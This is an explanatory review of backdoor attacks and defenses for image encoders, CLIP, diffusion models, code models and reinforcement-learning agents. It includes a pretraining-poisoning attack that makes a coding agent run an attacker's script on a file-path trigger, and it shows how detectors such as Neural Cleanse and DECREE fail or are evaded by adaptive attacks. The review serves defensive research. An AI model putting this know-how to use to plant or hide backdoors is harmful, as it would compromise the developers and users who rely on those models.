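# Backdoor defenses for self-supervised, multimodal and generative models

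## What is a backdoor, and which models are at issue?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model performs about as well as a model without a backdoor. Backdoors are therefore harder to notice than cruder sabotage of training data, which makes a model worse at everything and so shows up in routine testing. They also differ from adversarial examples, which exploit mistakes that a model trained without tampering happens to make, whereas a backdoor attacker creates the mistake and chooses its trigger. Some papers call backdoors "trojans".

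Research on backdoors in neural networks took off in 2017 and centered on image classifiers, where the attacker wants the model to output one label from a known list. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that researchers designed most defenses for such classifiers and for triggers with a fixed pattern. Many models now in wide use return something other than a label, such as a list of numbers, a picture, a program or a robot's movement, so a defense that checks each label in turn cannot be applied to them.

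### A patch that means "truck"

Suppose a company trains a classifier on 50,000 photographs, each labelled as one of ten things (cat, ship, truck and so on). An attacker gets access to 500 of them, none showing a truck, pastes a small white square into the corner of each and changes the label to "truck". Training adjusts the classifier until its answers match the labels, and in those 500 photographs only the square predicts the label. So the classifier learns to recognise trucks and, separately, to answer "truck" whenever the square is present.

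The white square is the trigger, and the label "truck" is the target, the output the attacker wants when the trigger is present. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or added, here 500 in 50,000, or 1%. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If the model labels 950 out of 1,000 new test pictures "truck" when the square is added, the ASR is 95%. The test pictures should not include real trucks, because labeling those correctly would count as a success. Clean performance is how well the model does its normal task on inputs without a trigger, in this case its accuracy on ordinary photographs. The attacker wants a high ASR but also high clean performance, because a buyer would reject a classifier that did poorly on ordinary photographs.

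In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) added a sticker showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, roughly the size of a Post-it note, to images of American stop signs and relabelled the images as speed-limit signs. The three resulting networks classified between 90% and 94% of the stickered stop signs as speed limits. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 87% to 90%, against 90% for an untampered network. A real Post-it on a stop sign near the researchers' office also worked. Testing on held-out photographs doesn't reveal the backdoor, because none of them contains the sticker. In a companion experiment on handwritten digits, the attack succeeded with a poisoning rate of 10%, which is much higher than in later work.

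### Two ways in

In the truck example, the attacker tampered with only the data, and somebody else trained the model. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) deliberately assumed a weak attacker of this kind, who adds a few samples to the training set but has no access to the learning system. Such attacks have since become easier because developers scrape training material from the public web. NIST points out that a publisher may distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and that an attacker can buy some of the domains and fill them with other content.

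A small amount of poisoned data can be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that issues terminal commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. When the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", the attack success rate (ASR) for the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, was 92.7%. The poisoned models matched clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never issued the command without the trigger. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the ASR was only 10.5%, so the poisoning rate alone is a poor guide to how dangerous an attack is. The ASR also varied with model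 size, and the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached only 13.1% with the file-path trigger.

The other way to plant a backdoor is to release a model that already contains it. Gu and colleagues considered this from the start, since many users pay a cloud service to train a network for them or download a ready-made one and adapt it. Here the attacker controls the training. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) expresses the attacker's objective as the sum of two losses, one for giving correct answers on clean examples and one for giving the target on triggered examples, which training minimizes together. An attacker can also implant a backdoor without retraining. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a technique called Lazarus, which makes small changes to a model so that an agent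 executes the attacker's command when a trigger appears.

A virus scanner is little help against such a model because the file need not contain malicious code. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likens the backdoor to a learned instruction to act a certain way when a particular phrase appears. Adapting the model to a new task does not reliably remove the backdoor either. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored model that classified American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The new network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs but 61.6% accurate on those with the original trigger sticker.

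Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that coding agents are exposed to both routes, through poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). Of the 16 studies of backdoor attacks on code models that Chen and colleagues collected, 13 poisoned data and 4 poisoned models, including one that did both. Some attacks fall between the two routes. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, consider an attacker who publishes a simulator that other people use to train their robots. The victim runs the training, but the attacker's software generates the data during training.

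### The models

An encoder is a network that turns an input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input and that other systems then use. Contrastive learning trains an image encoder without labels. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) explains the idea with SimCLR, which makes two altered copies of every picture in a batch by changes such as random cropping and blurring. Two copies of the same picture form a positive pair, and copies of two different pictures form a negative pair. Training makes the embeddings of positive pairs more similar and those of negative pairs less similar. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. (SimCLR actually compares the outputs of a small extra network on top of the encoder.) After training, similar pictures should have similar embeddings, so a developer can train a small downstream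 classifier on top of the encoder with few labelled examples. An attacker therefore targets the embedding. If pictures with the trigger get the embedding of a truck, a downstream classifier that has a truck class will label them as trucks, even though its own training was clean. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) reviews attacks that enter through the pretraining data and others that enter through updates to the model.

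CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, applies the same principle to two encoders, one for images and one for text. An image and its own caption make a positive pair, and an image and another image's caption make a negative one. A batch of 100 captioned images yields 100 positive pairs and 9,900 negative ones. Because the two encoders produce comparable embeddings, CLIP can classify images without any labelled examples. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a truck", and CLIP picks the sentence whose embedding is most similar to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification, and its classes are not set until the user writes them. An attacker who can add captioned images to the training set can pair images that carry a patch with captions about trucks.

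Diffusion models generate images using a standard method described in *Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025). During training, a fixed procedure repeatedly adds a little random noise to an image until only noise remains, and a network learns to undo the steps. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. In a text-to-image model, a written prompt guides each step, and a cross-attention map records which parts of the image each word influences. Either of the model's two inputs, the starting noise or the prompt, can carry the trigger. Backdoor targets vary more than they do in classifiers. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into five types: one fixed image whatever the prompt, a patch stamped on the picture, an added object, a replaced object (a cat where the prompt asked for a dog) and an imposed style.

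Code models are language models that work on programs. Some judge code, for instance by deciding whether a function contains a defect, and an attacker wants these to give a wrong verdict. Others write or complete code, and there the attacker typically wants an insecure line in an otherwise sensible program. Chen and colleagues list variable names, words in comments and snippets of dead code, which has no effect on what the program does, among the usual triggers. Changing a few pixels rarely harms a photograph, but a careless edit can stop a program from compiling and reveal the attack, so attackers often rename variables or add dead code.

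A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. It repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives rewards, and from this it learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. The attacker wants the agent to take a particular action in any state that contains the trigger. *PNAct* (2025) gives a coloured patch in an image and a red sports car in a video as examples of triggers. In one test by Rathbun and colleagues, a small wheeled robot crossed an intersection safely until the trigger appeared, then accelerated into another robot. For an agent, the poisoning rate is the proportion of training states in which the trigger appears.

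| Model | Input | Output | Typical trigger | Typical target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | Image | Embedding | Small patch on the image | Embedding of a class the attacker chose |
| CLIP-style pair | Image and text | An embedding for each | Small patch on the image | A match with the attacker's caption |
| Diffusion model | Noise, often with a prompt | Image | Pattern in the noise, or a word in the prompt | Fixed image, replaced object or imposed style |
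| Code model | Code or a written request | Verdict on the code, or new code | Dead code or a renamed variable | Wrong verdict, or insecure code |
| Reinforcement-learning policy | Observed state | Action | Coloured patch, or a sequence of moves | Harmful action |

### Where a defender can act

Depending on their access, a defender can intervene in the training data, in the finished model or when an input arrives. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) divides defenses for code models similarly, and the division also applies to the other models.

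Filtering the training data means finding and removing poisoned examples before training. Only whoever trains the model can do this, because a company that downloads a finished encoder usually never sees the data. According to NIST, filters work better when a fairly large share of the data is poisoned and worse against stealthy attacks. Chen and colleagues describe a test on code-completion models in which two well-known filters discarded most of the legitimate files and kept many of the poisoned ones.

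A defender given a finished model has two tasks, detecting any backdoor and removing it. Most methods for either task need white-box access, the ability to read the model's weights and internal activity. One detection method, trigger inversion, uses optimisation to search for an input pattern that would activate a suspected backdoor. Another trains a second network to tell backdoored models from clean ones, which requires thousands of example models. To remove a backdoor, the defender can prune suspicious parts of the network or train it further on clean data.

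The remaining option is to leave the model unchanged and screen each input, then refuse any that appear to contain a trigger or remove the trigger from them. Some screening methods need only black-box access, meaning the ability to submit inputs and see outputs, which is all that a customer of an online service has. However, the backdoor remains in the model, and the defender has to run the check on every query.

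All three depend on some assumption about what makes a backdoor unusual. NIST cites a result that, without assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. A network that labels an image "truck" because it contains a white square is doing the same sort of thing as one that labels an image "zebra" because it contains stripes, and nothing in the arithmetic marks one of the associations as illegitimate. The defender has to assume some difference, for example that the trigger is smaller than a natural feature or has a stronger effect, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

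### Measuring attacks and defenses

In principle, the two numbers from the truck example are enough to judge a method that removes backdoors. The ASR should fall to about the level of a clean model, and clean performance should not change. What these numbers measure depends on the model. An encoder's output isn't right or wrong in itself, so researchers build downstream classifiers on the encoder and measure those. For an image generator, the ASR depends on judging whether a picture shows the target, and Lin and colleagues use other AI models for this, including GPT-4o. They assess clean performance partly with FID, a statistical distance between two sets of images, where lower is better. When an agent's actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, Rathbun and colleagues replace the success rate with the average distance between the agent's action and the target. They judge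 clean performance by the reward the agent earns.

Papers can also count successes differently when they report ASR. Hu and colleagues report 92.7%, counting a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the malicious command. They argue that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable, but the figure is not comparable with an ASR based on a single attempt per prompt.

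Detectors are measured by their true positive rate, the share of poisoned cases they flag, and their false positive rate, the share of clean cases they flag by mistake. A case may be a training example, an input at run time or an entire model. Because poison is rare, even a low false positive rate can flag more clean cases than poisoned ones. Suppose 0.1% of a million training images are poisoned, and a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 950 of the 1,000 poisoned images and discards 9,990 clean ones. The developer can spare those clean images, so the 50 poisoned ones that remain are the greater concern. At run time, the same false positive rate rejects one in every hundred inputs from honest users.

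Most detectors produce a score, and the defender picks the threshold for raising an alarm. A lower threshold catches more poisoned cases but also flags more clean ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds as the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 may still miss many poisoned cases at the low false positive rates needed in practice.

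These scores also depend on which attacks the testers tried. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defense, is a harder test. NIST reports that in the related field of adversarial examples, one group of researchers used adaptive attacks to get around 13 published defenses.

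## Why do defenses built for classifiers fail here?

Neural Cleanse, an influential scanner for trained classifiers, measures how small a change to the input will produce each possible label. Encoders and generators have no labels to scan, and defenses that look for poisoned examples instead of target labels are also less effective on some of these models.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

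*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al.) is based on how much an image must change to fool a network. To make a clean network answer "truck" for every photograph, someone would have to paint over a large part of each one. If the network has a backdoor that responds to a small white square, adding the square is enough. The smallest change that produces the attacker's label is therefore no larger than the trigger, and it is usually much smaller than the change needed to produce any other label.

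The defender needs white-box access and a set of clean, correctly labelled images, but no poisoned ones. The first step is to suppose that one label, say "truck", is the target and to search for the smallest trigger that sends all other images there. A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which gives every pixel a colour, and a mask m, which gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1. Stamping it on an image x produces

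x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. Values in between let the defender adjust the mask gradually, by the same kind of optimisation that trains networks, to minimise

loss("truck", f(x′)) + λ · |m|

Here f is the network, and the first term is small when the network classifies the stamped images as trucks. The term |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels replaced, and λ sets its weight. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the network still classifies more than 99% of the images as trucks.

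The defender then repeats the search for every other label and compares the sizes of the resulting triggers. Suppose ten labels give sizes of 100, 96, 104, 98, 102, 95, 105, 99, 101 and 20. The median is 99.5. The first nine sizes are between 0.5 and 5.5 away from it, and the last is 79.5 away. The median of these ten distances is 3, a measure of spread that one extreme value hardly affects. Multiplying it by 1.4826, which puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve, gives 4.45. A label's anomaly index is its own distance divided by this number, which for the last label is 79.5 / 4.45, or about 18. The test flags only unusually small triggers with an index above 2, so it flags only the last label.

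Wang and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while the clean version of each stayed below 2. The recovered triggers also helped repair the networks. For the traffic-sign network, they stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of a small clean training set, kept the correct labels and trained for one more pass through the data. This cut the ASR of the attacker's own trigger from 97.4% to 0.14%, but also lowered accuracy from 96.5% to 92.9%.

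The method has limits even on classifiers. Its computation grows with the number of labels. Scanning a network that recognised 1,283 people took 5.2 hours, although stopping most of the searches early cut this to 1.3 hours. The outlier test also works only if most labels are clean. It became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 traffic signs had their own backdoors, though each search still recovered the right trigger. On images of 32 by 32 pixels, a white square larger than 14 by 14 went undetected because it was about as large as the triggers found for clean labels.

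Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that the test can never flag anything when there are only two labels. If the sizes are 20 and 100, the median is 60 and both sizes lie 40 away from it, so the median distance is also 40. The index is 40 / (1.4826 × 40), or about 0.67. The 40s cancel, so any other pair of unequal sizes gives the same index. A code model that only decides whether a function contains a defect has two labels, so it would pass this test however badly an attacker had tampered with it.

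Qiu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse often fails on large networks too. They trained clean and backdoored versions of four large architectures on two image datasets, using a small patch trigger that Neural Cleanse should handle. Its anomaly index fell on the correct side of the threshold for both versions in only one of the eight combinations of architecture and dataset.

### What other classifier defenses rely on

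Other defenses look for the poisoned examples or their traces inside the network. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes an early one. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records the activity of its second-to-last layer for each training image. In the class that the attacker targeted, this activity should form two groups, because the network classifies some images as trucks by their wheels and others by their white square. The defender looks for the class that splits most cleanly in two and treats the smaller group as poisoned. SCAn, a later method, uses a more elaborate statistical model to find a class that mixes two populations.

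Fine-pruning applies a similar idea to a trained model. If the backdoor uses its own neurons, they should be nearly inactive on clean images, so the defender removes the least active neurons until accuracy starts to drop.

Another clue is the speed of learning. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) trained a network on data poisoned by each of nine attacks and tracked the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. In all nine cases the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and in six it was almost zero on poisoned images after two passes through the data. This is because a trigger such as a white square is much easier to learn than the appearance of a truck. To widen the gap, the defense pushes an image's loss back up whenever it drops below 0.5 early in training. Clean images stay near that level, while poisoned ones still fall below it.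 The defender then isolates the images with the lowest loss, typically 1% of the data, and continues training normally on the rest and in reverse on the isolated images. Because every poisoned image links the same trigger to the same label, unlearning the link on a few of them weakens it for all. Isolating 1% was enough even when half the data was poisoned.

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) works at run time and needs only black-box access to the model. It blends each incoming image with several others and checks how much the model's predictions vary. In the paper's example, an attacker has trained a digit recogniser to predict "7" whenever a small square is present. Blending a clean 8 with a 5, a 3 and a 0 produces varied predictions, but an 8 with the square produces "7" every time. The defender measures the variation as entropy, which is zero when all the predictions agree, and rejects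 inputs whose entropy is too low. With a threshold that rejected 1% of clean images, fewer than 1% of triggered images got through overall. The method depends on a trigger that works on any image and always leads to the same prediction.

The table sets out these assumptions and the models for which they break down.

| Assumption | Defenses that depend on it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The target is on a finite list of labels | Neural Cleanse | Encoders, CLIP until the user writes the classes, image generators, models that write code, agents with continuous actions |
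| Every triggered input gives the same output | Neural Cleanse, STRIP | Image generators whose target is an object or a style, models that write code |
| Poisoned examples look different from clean ones inside the network | Activation clustering, SCAn, fine-pruning | Contrastive image encoders |
| The network learns poisoned examples faster | Anti-Backdoor Learning | Contrastive image encoders |

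### Models without a list to scan

An encoder has no labels, but a defender could train a downstream classifier on top of it and scan that. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, using an encoder whose backdoor gave triggered images the embedding of a digit "1" from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They trained three downstream classifiers on the encoder and ran Neural Cleanse on each. It flagged the SVHN classifier, which scored 2.18, just over the threshold. It missed the backdoor in the classifiers for STL-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and German traffic signs, which scored 1.23 and 1.49. ABS, a scanner that looks for a few neurons carrying the backdoor, also flagged only the SVHN classifier.

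This test covered only one encoder, and a score of 2.18 is a narrow success, but the pattern is what one would expect. The backdoor was always in the encoder, but the scanner had a target to find only when the classifier had a label for the digit "1". To use this approach, a defender would have to guess which task the attacker had in mind and obtain labelled data for it. Someone who publishes an encoder for general use can't do that for every task its users might choose.

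Zero-shot classification has no downstream classifier to scan. A defender could write captions for CLIP and treat them as labels, but would again have to guess the attacker's target.

A second network trained to recognise backdoored models needs no list, but the version that Feng and colleagues considered requires 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored encoders as examples. They cite a figure of 48 hours for each backdoored encoder, so producing the backdoored ones alone would take one machine about 11 years.

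Diffusion models differ even more from classifiers. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) finds that each step of a typical scan needs a label. The search for a trigger uses the classifier's loss, which a diffusion model doesn't have. Some scanners then check a recovered trigger by counting how many images change label, but a generated picture has no label to change, and the defender doesn't know which picture the attacker wants. Without labels, a scanner also can't compare trigger sizes across them. If the target is a style or an added object, the triggered pictures may also differ from one another as much as ordinary ones do.

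Models that write code also have no list of target outputs to search, since an attacker's insecure line can appear in any number of different programs. The search is also harder because it relies on changing pixels by small amounts, and a variable name can't be changed gradually. For a reinforcement-learning agent with only a handful of possible actions, a defender could search for a pattern that forces each one, but this doesn't work when the output is continuous, such as a steering angle. A mask over one image also can't represent a trigger made up of a sequence of moves.

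### Poisoned images that blend in

Contrastive encoders also weaken defenses that never use a list of targets, because of how attackers poison unlabelled data. With no labels to change, an attacker has to start with images of the target class, such as trucks, and let training connect the trigger to them.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, do this with an attack called CTRL. Its trigger is a faint ripple over the whole image, made by strengthening certain frequencies in the colour channels. People can't see it, and it survives the random cropping that contrastive training applies, which often removes a patch. With SimCLR and 1% of the training images poisoned, CTRL had an ASR of 85.3% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. An earlier attack had an ASR of 33.2% when it placed a patch at random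 and 10.5%, about the level of chance, when the patch was fixed in a corner. CTRL's ASR fell to 20.4% on ImageNet-100, which has a hundred classes.

A simplified calculation shows how training makes the connection. Let f(x) be the embedding of a clean truck and f(r) that of the trigger, and suppose that the embedding of a poisoned truck is a mixture of the two, (1 − α) f(x) + α f(r), where α is the trigger's share. Contrastive training increases the product of the embeddings of the picture's two altered copies. Multiplied out, the product contains one term that matches truck with truck, another that matches trigger with trigger, and a cross term:

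α(1 − α) · [f(x) · f(r⁺) + f(r) · f(x⁺)]

The plus sign marks the second copy. Increasing the cross term brings the trigger and the trucks closer together, so other images that later carry the trigger end up among the trucks. The factor α(1 − α) is zero when the trigger's share is 0 or 1, so a trigger that is too strong leaves too little of the truck for the attack to work. This doesn't happen when the attacker can label the image "truck".

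Largely the same team then compared supervised and contrastive training in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023). They poisoned 1% of the training images in each setting, mostly choosing images from the target class and leaving any labels correct. They used both the ripple, which they call a functional trigger, and a 5-by-5-pixel patch.

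They defined an entanglement ratio to measure how thoroughly the poisoned images mix with clean ones. They collected 800 images from each class, plus 800 poisoned images treated as an extra class. They then took 1,000 other clean images of the target class and found each one's nearest neighbours among the collected images in the encoder's embedding space. The ratio for a class is the share of those neighbours that belong to it. After supervised training, poisoned images were no more common among the neighbours than images of unrelated classes, but after contrastive training they were much more common. For example, with the contrastive method MoCo on a dataset of 100 classes, poisoned images and genuine images of the target class each made up around 31% of the neighbours.

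Varying the trigger's strength supported the explanation. As the trigger got stronger, the ASR in supervised training rose to about 100% and stayed there, while in contrastive training it rose and then collapsed. With SimCLR, the ASR in this experiment was 57.0% for a patch 5 pixels wide and only 0.1% for one 10 pixels wide.

Li and colleagues then ran the classifier defenses on CIFAR-10, with SimCLR as the contrastive method in most tests. The table pairs results for the same type of trigger.

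| Defense and measure | Trigger | Supervised | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning: poison found when isolating 1% of images | Ripple | 92.8% | 2.4% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning: same measure | Patch | 93.6% | 0.8% |
| SCAn: true positive rate at a 2% false positive rate | Ripple | 68.0% | 28.0% |
| SCAn: same measure | Patch | 85.5% | 76.7% |
| STRIP: true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate | Patch | 2.4% | 0.8% |
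| Neural Cleanse: anomaly index (threshold 2) | Patch | 4.57 | 1.09 |
| Neural Cleanse: same measure | Ripple | 1.47 | 0.72 |

The failure is clearest for Anti-Backdoor Learning. Of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, 500 were poisoned, and the defense isolated 500. With the ripple trigger, it caught 464 of the poisoned images in supervised training but only 12 in contrastive training, where picking at random would have caught about 5. In contrastive training, the network has to learn the truck as well as the trigger from each poisoned image, so the loss on those images falls about as fast as on the others. The loss still carried some signal, since isolating 20% of the data caught 63.6% of the poisoned images, but this also removed almost a fifth of the clean ones.

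Activation clustering did no better, even when given the correct labels. The target class split into two groups less cleanly than some unpoisoned classes did, so the method would have flagged the wrong class. Fine-pruning removed the supervised backdoor after cutting about 240 neurons, with an acceptable loss of accuracy. On the contrastive encoder, ASR and accuracy fell together, and the backdoor disappeared only when almost all the neurons in the layer had been pruned.

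The SCAn results give weaker support to the idea that entanglement defeats any method that separates poisoned from clean data. SCAn lost most of its detection power against the ripple trigger, but at a 2% false positive rate it still found three-quarters of the patch-triggered images under contrastive learning. Its success therefore depends on the trigger as well as on how the model learns.

STRIP fails here partly because the attacker poisoned only correctly labelled images, which attackers can also do when targeting classifiers. Against the contrastive encoder, STRIP found 1.1% of inputs with the ripple at a 1% false positive rate, which is no better than guessing. But it also did badly on the supervised patch attack, which likewise poisoned only images that really belonged to the target class. Its true positive rate there rose from 2.4% to 30.6% when the attack used the usual method of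 stamping images from other classes and changing their labels.

For Neural Cleanse, the patch trigger gives the fairer comparison. The scanner flagged the supervised network, with a score of 4.57, but missed the contrastive one, which scored 1.09. It missed both networks with the ripple trigger, so that result shows a weakness of the scanner and reveals little about contrastive learning. Even the patch comparison is imperfect, because patches are a weaker attack on contrastive encoders, and a weak backdoor may leave less of a shortcut for the search to find.

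Training a downstream classifier on clean data from another dataset did not make these encoders safe. Li and colleagues poisoned an encoder during training on a hundred-class dataset and then used it to classify CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 53.3% on clean images and 18.1% on images with the trigger, most of which the classifier assigned to a single wrong class. The backdoor can therefore harm a downstream task that lacks the attacker's intended label, which makes the two passes in Feng and colleagues' test more worrying.

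The same study found that poisoned images, though close to the target class, lie much closer to one another than clean images of any class do, which might help defenders. Li and colleagues used a clustering program to remove the densest groups from the training data and then retrained the encoder. One setting removed 96.6% of the poisoned images and 10.2% of the clean ones, and the new encoder had an ASR of 13.3%. Another setting kept nearly all the clean images but left about 100 poisoned ones, enough for an ASR of 43.8%. They also pruned the parts of the network that react most strongly to small changes in their input, a method that requires no data. This lowered the ASR to 14.3% with an accuracy of 80.4%, but it worked over a much narrower range of settings than it does for a supervised network.

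### Searching without a label

Trigger inversion can work without labels. The search in Neural Cleanse balances the loss for a chosen label against the size of the mask. Only the loss needs a classifier, since mask size is meaningful for any model that takes an image. A defender can therefore keep the search and replace the label with some other sign that a backdoor has been activated.

Feng and colleagues search image encoders for a small trigger that gives many different images nearly the same embedding, without needing to know what that embedding represents. An and colleagues search diffusion models for a pattern in the starting noise that shifts the output as a planted trigger would. Neither search produces triggers for other labels to compare against, so the outlier test can't be used either. Feng and colleagues instead judge the recovered trigger by a normalised measure of its size,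 while An and colleagues generate a batch of images with it and check whether they are suspiciously similar.

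## How can a backdoored image encoder be found and repaired without labels?

Someone who downloads an image encoder can read its weights and collect a few thousand unlabelled images, but usually can't access the training data and doesn't know the attacker's goal. Feng and colleagues devised a method that needs only the weights and unlabelled images. It searches for a small trigger that gives many different images nearly the same embedding. The method works well against attacks such as BadEncoder, which leave a clear trace in the embeddings.

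### How BadEncoder plants a backdoor

Jia and colleagues consider an attacker who takes a clean encoder f, trains it further into a backdoored encoder f′ and publishes the result. The attacker needs a trigger e, such as a white square, a set of unlabelled images x, and a reference image r of the target class, for instance a photograph of a truck from the internet. If s is cosine similarity and x ⊕ e is an image with the trigger on it, the extra training maximises the average of

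s(f′(x ⊕ e), f′(r)) + λ₁ · s(f′(r), f(r)) + λ₂ · s(f′(x), f(x))

The first term pulls every triggered image towards the reference truck. The second keeps the reference truck where the clean encoder put it, among other trucks. The third keeps clean images where they were, which preserves clean performance. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ both default to 1.

Jia and colleagues removed each term in turn, using an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and a downstream classifier for STL-10. With all three terms, the ASR was 99.7% and accuracy was 76.2%, compared with 76.1% for the clean encoder. The ASR dropped to 9.5% without the first term and to 59.2% without the second. Without the third, accuracy fell to 50.1% and the ASR to 9.1%, because the classifier no longer recognised the reference truck.

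A downstream classifier inherits the backdoor because f′ embeds triggered images near the reference image of a truck, in the region that the classifier learns to label "truck". The attack works only if the classifier labels the reference image correctly. Two other truck photographs, which it misclassified, gave ASRs of 11.6% and 0.2% when each was used alone. Using both with the original photograph brought the ASR back to 99.2%, so an attacker who is unsure of a reference image can use several.

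The attacker doesn't need the encoder's original training data either. With 10,000 photographs of food as the unlabelled images, the ASR was still 98.2% on STL-10, but 84.8% on house numbers. Jia and colleagues also planted backdoors in OpenAI's CLIP. In zero-shot classification, the ASR was at least 99.8% on all three tasks, and accuracy fell by at most 1.8 percentage points. They then trained a second network to recognise backdoored encoders, using 200 clean and 200 backdoored examples. Its average accuracy on six new encoders was 52%, barely better than chance.

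### DECREE: searching for a collapse

DECREE, a detector by Feng and colleagues, starts from a measurement of the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of 1,024 CIFAR-10 images.

| Encoder | Images without the trigger | Images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored | 0.24 | 0.99 |

The backdoored encoder gives all triggered images nearly the same embedding, because BadEncoder pulls them towards the same reference. The trigger patch has little effect on a clean encoder's embeddings. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can therefore search for the smallest patch that makes the embeddings of different images nearly identical. In a clean encoder, only a much larger change should do this.

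DECREE stamps a candidate trigger on each image x in the same way as Neural Cleanse, giving x′, so the mask m is again the share of each pixel that the pattern Δ replaces. (Feng and colleagues' printed formula makes it the share that stays. Minimising that would replace the whole image, which is the opposite of what they intend.) The search then solves a constrained problem:

minimise |m|, subject to the average of s(f(x′ₚ), f(x′_q)) over all pairs of images p and q being above 0.99

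Here f is the suspect encoder. The search starts with a random trigger, stamps it on a batch of images and compares their embeddings pair by pair. It then adjusts the trigger's mask and pattern and repeats these steps until the embeddings are nearly identical and the mask is as small as the search can make it.

DECREE divides the mask's norm, |m|, by the largest norm an input image can have, and flags the encoder if the ratio is below 0.1. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the largest norm is 3,072, the number of colour values in the image. When the planted trigger was a white square of 10 by 10 pixels, the recovered mask had a norm of 114 and a ratio of 0.037.

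DECREE needs only one search per encoder, which took 15 to 20 seconds on small encoders. Scanning a downstream classifier instead requires training one first, which took about an hour. DECREE also needs little data. In one test, 50 images gave almost the same result as 1,000. The images can come from a different dataset than the encoder's training data.

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders, 111 clean and 333 backdoored. Some attacks targeted the embedding of an image, and others, on CLIP, targeted the embedding of a caption. DECREE caught 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two clean ones. Its accuracy was lowest, at 87.5%, on CLIP encoders whose target was a caption containing the word "one", where it missed three of the 12 backdoored encoders. Feng and colleagues think this happened because the attacker uses many phrasings of the caption ("a photo of a…", "a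 blurry photo of the…"), so the embeddings of triggered images gather around several points instead of one.

These conditions were favourable because, for the attacks with an image as the target, the test included only encoders with an ASR of at least 99%, and a backdoor that strong should produce a tight cluster. Feng and colleagues therefore also tried an adaptive attack that adds a penalty, weighted by α, for similarity between triggered images. The table gives averages over ten encoders for each value of α.

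| α | ASR | Accuracy | Recovered trigger (flagged below 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 76.2% | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 73.0% | 0.084 |
| 1 | 69.9% | 72.5% | 0.140 |
| 2 | 31.0% | 72.1% | 0.276 |

At α = 1 the attack evades detection, but its ASR falls from over 99% to 69.9%. Pulling all triggered images towards one reference conflicts with pushing them away from each other. Feng and colleagues conclude that evading DECREE while keeping a high ASR is hard. But many attackers would accept 69.9%, and the experiment tried only one crude way of spreading the images out.

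### Attacks that avoid the collapse

DECREE also missed two existing attacks that were not designed to evade it, CTRL and SSL-Backdoor. Both poison the training data instead of retraining the encoder. CTRL, by Li and colleagues, spreads a faint ripple over the whole image, while SSL-Backdoor pastes a patch on some unlabelled images of the target class. For both attacks, the recovered triggers had a ratio of about 0.23, well above the threshold below which DECREE flags an encoder.

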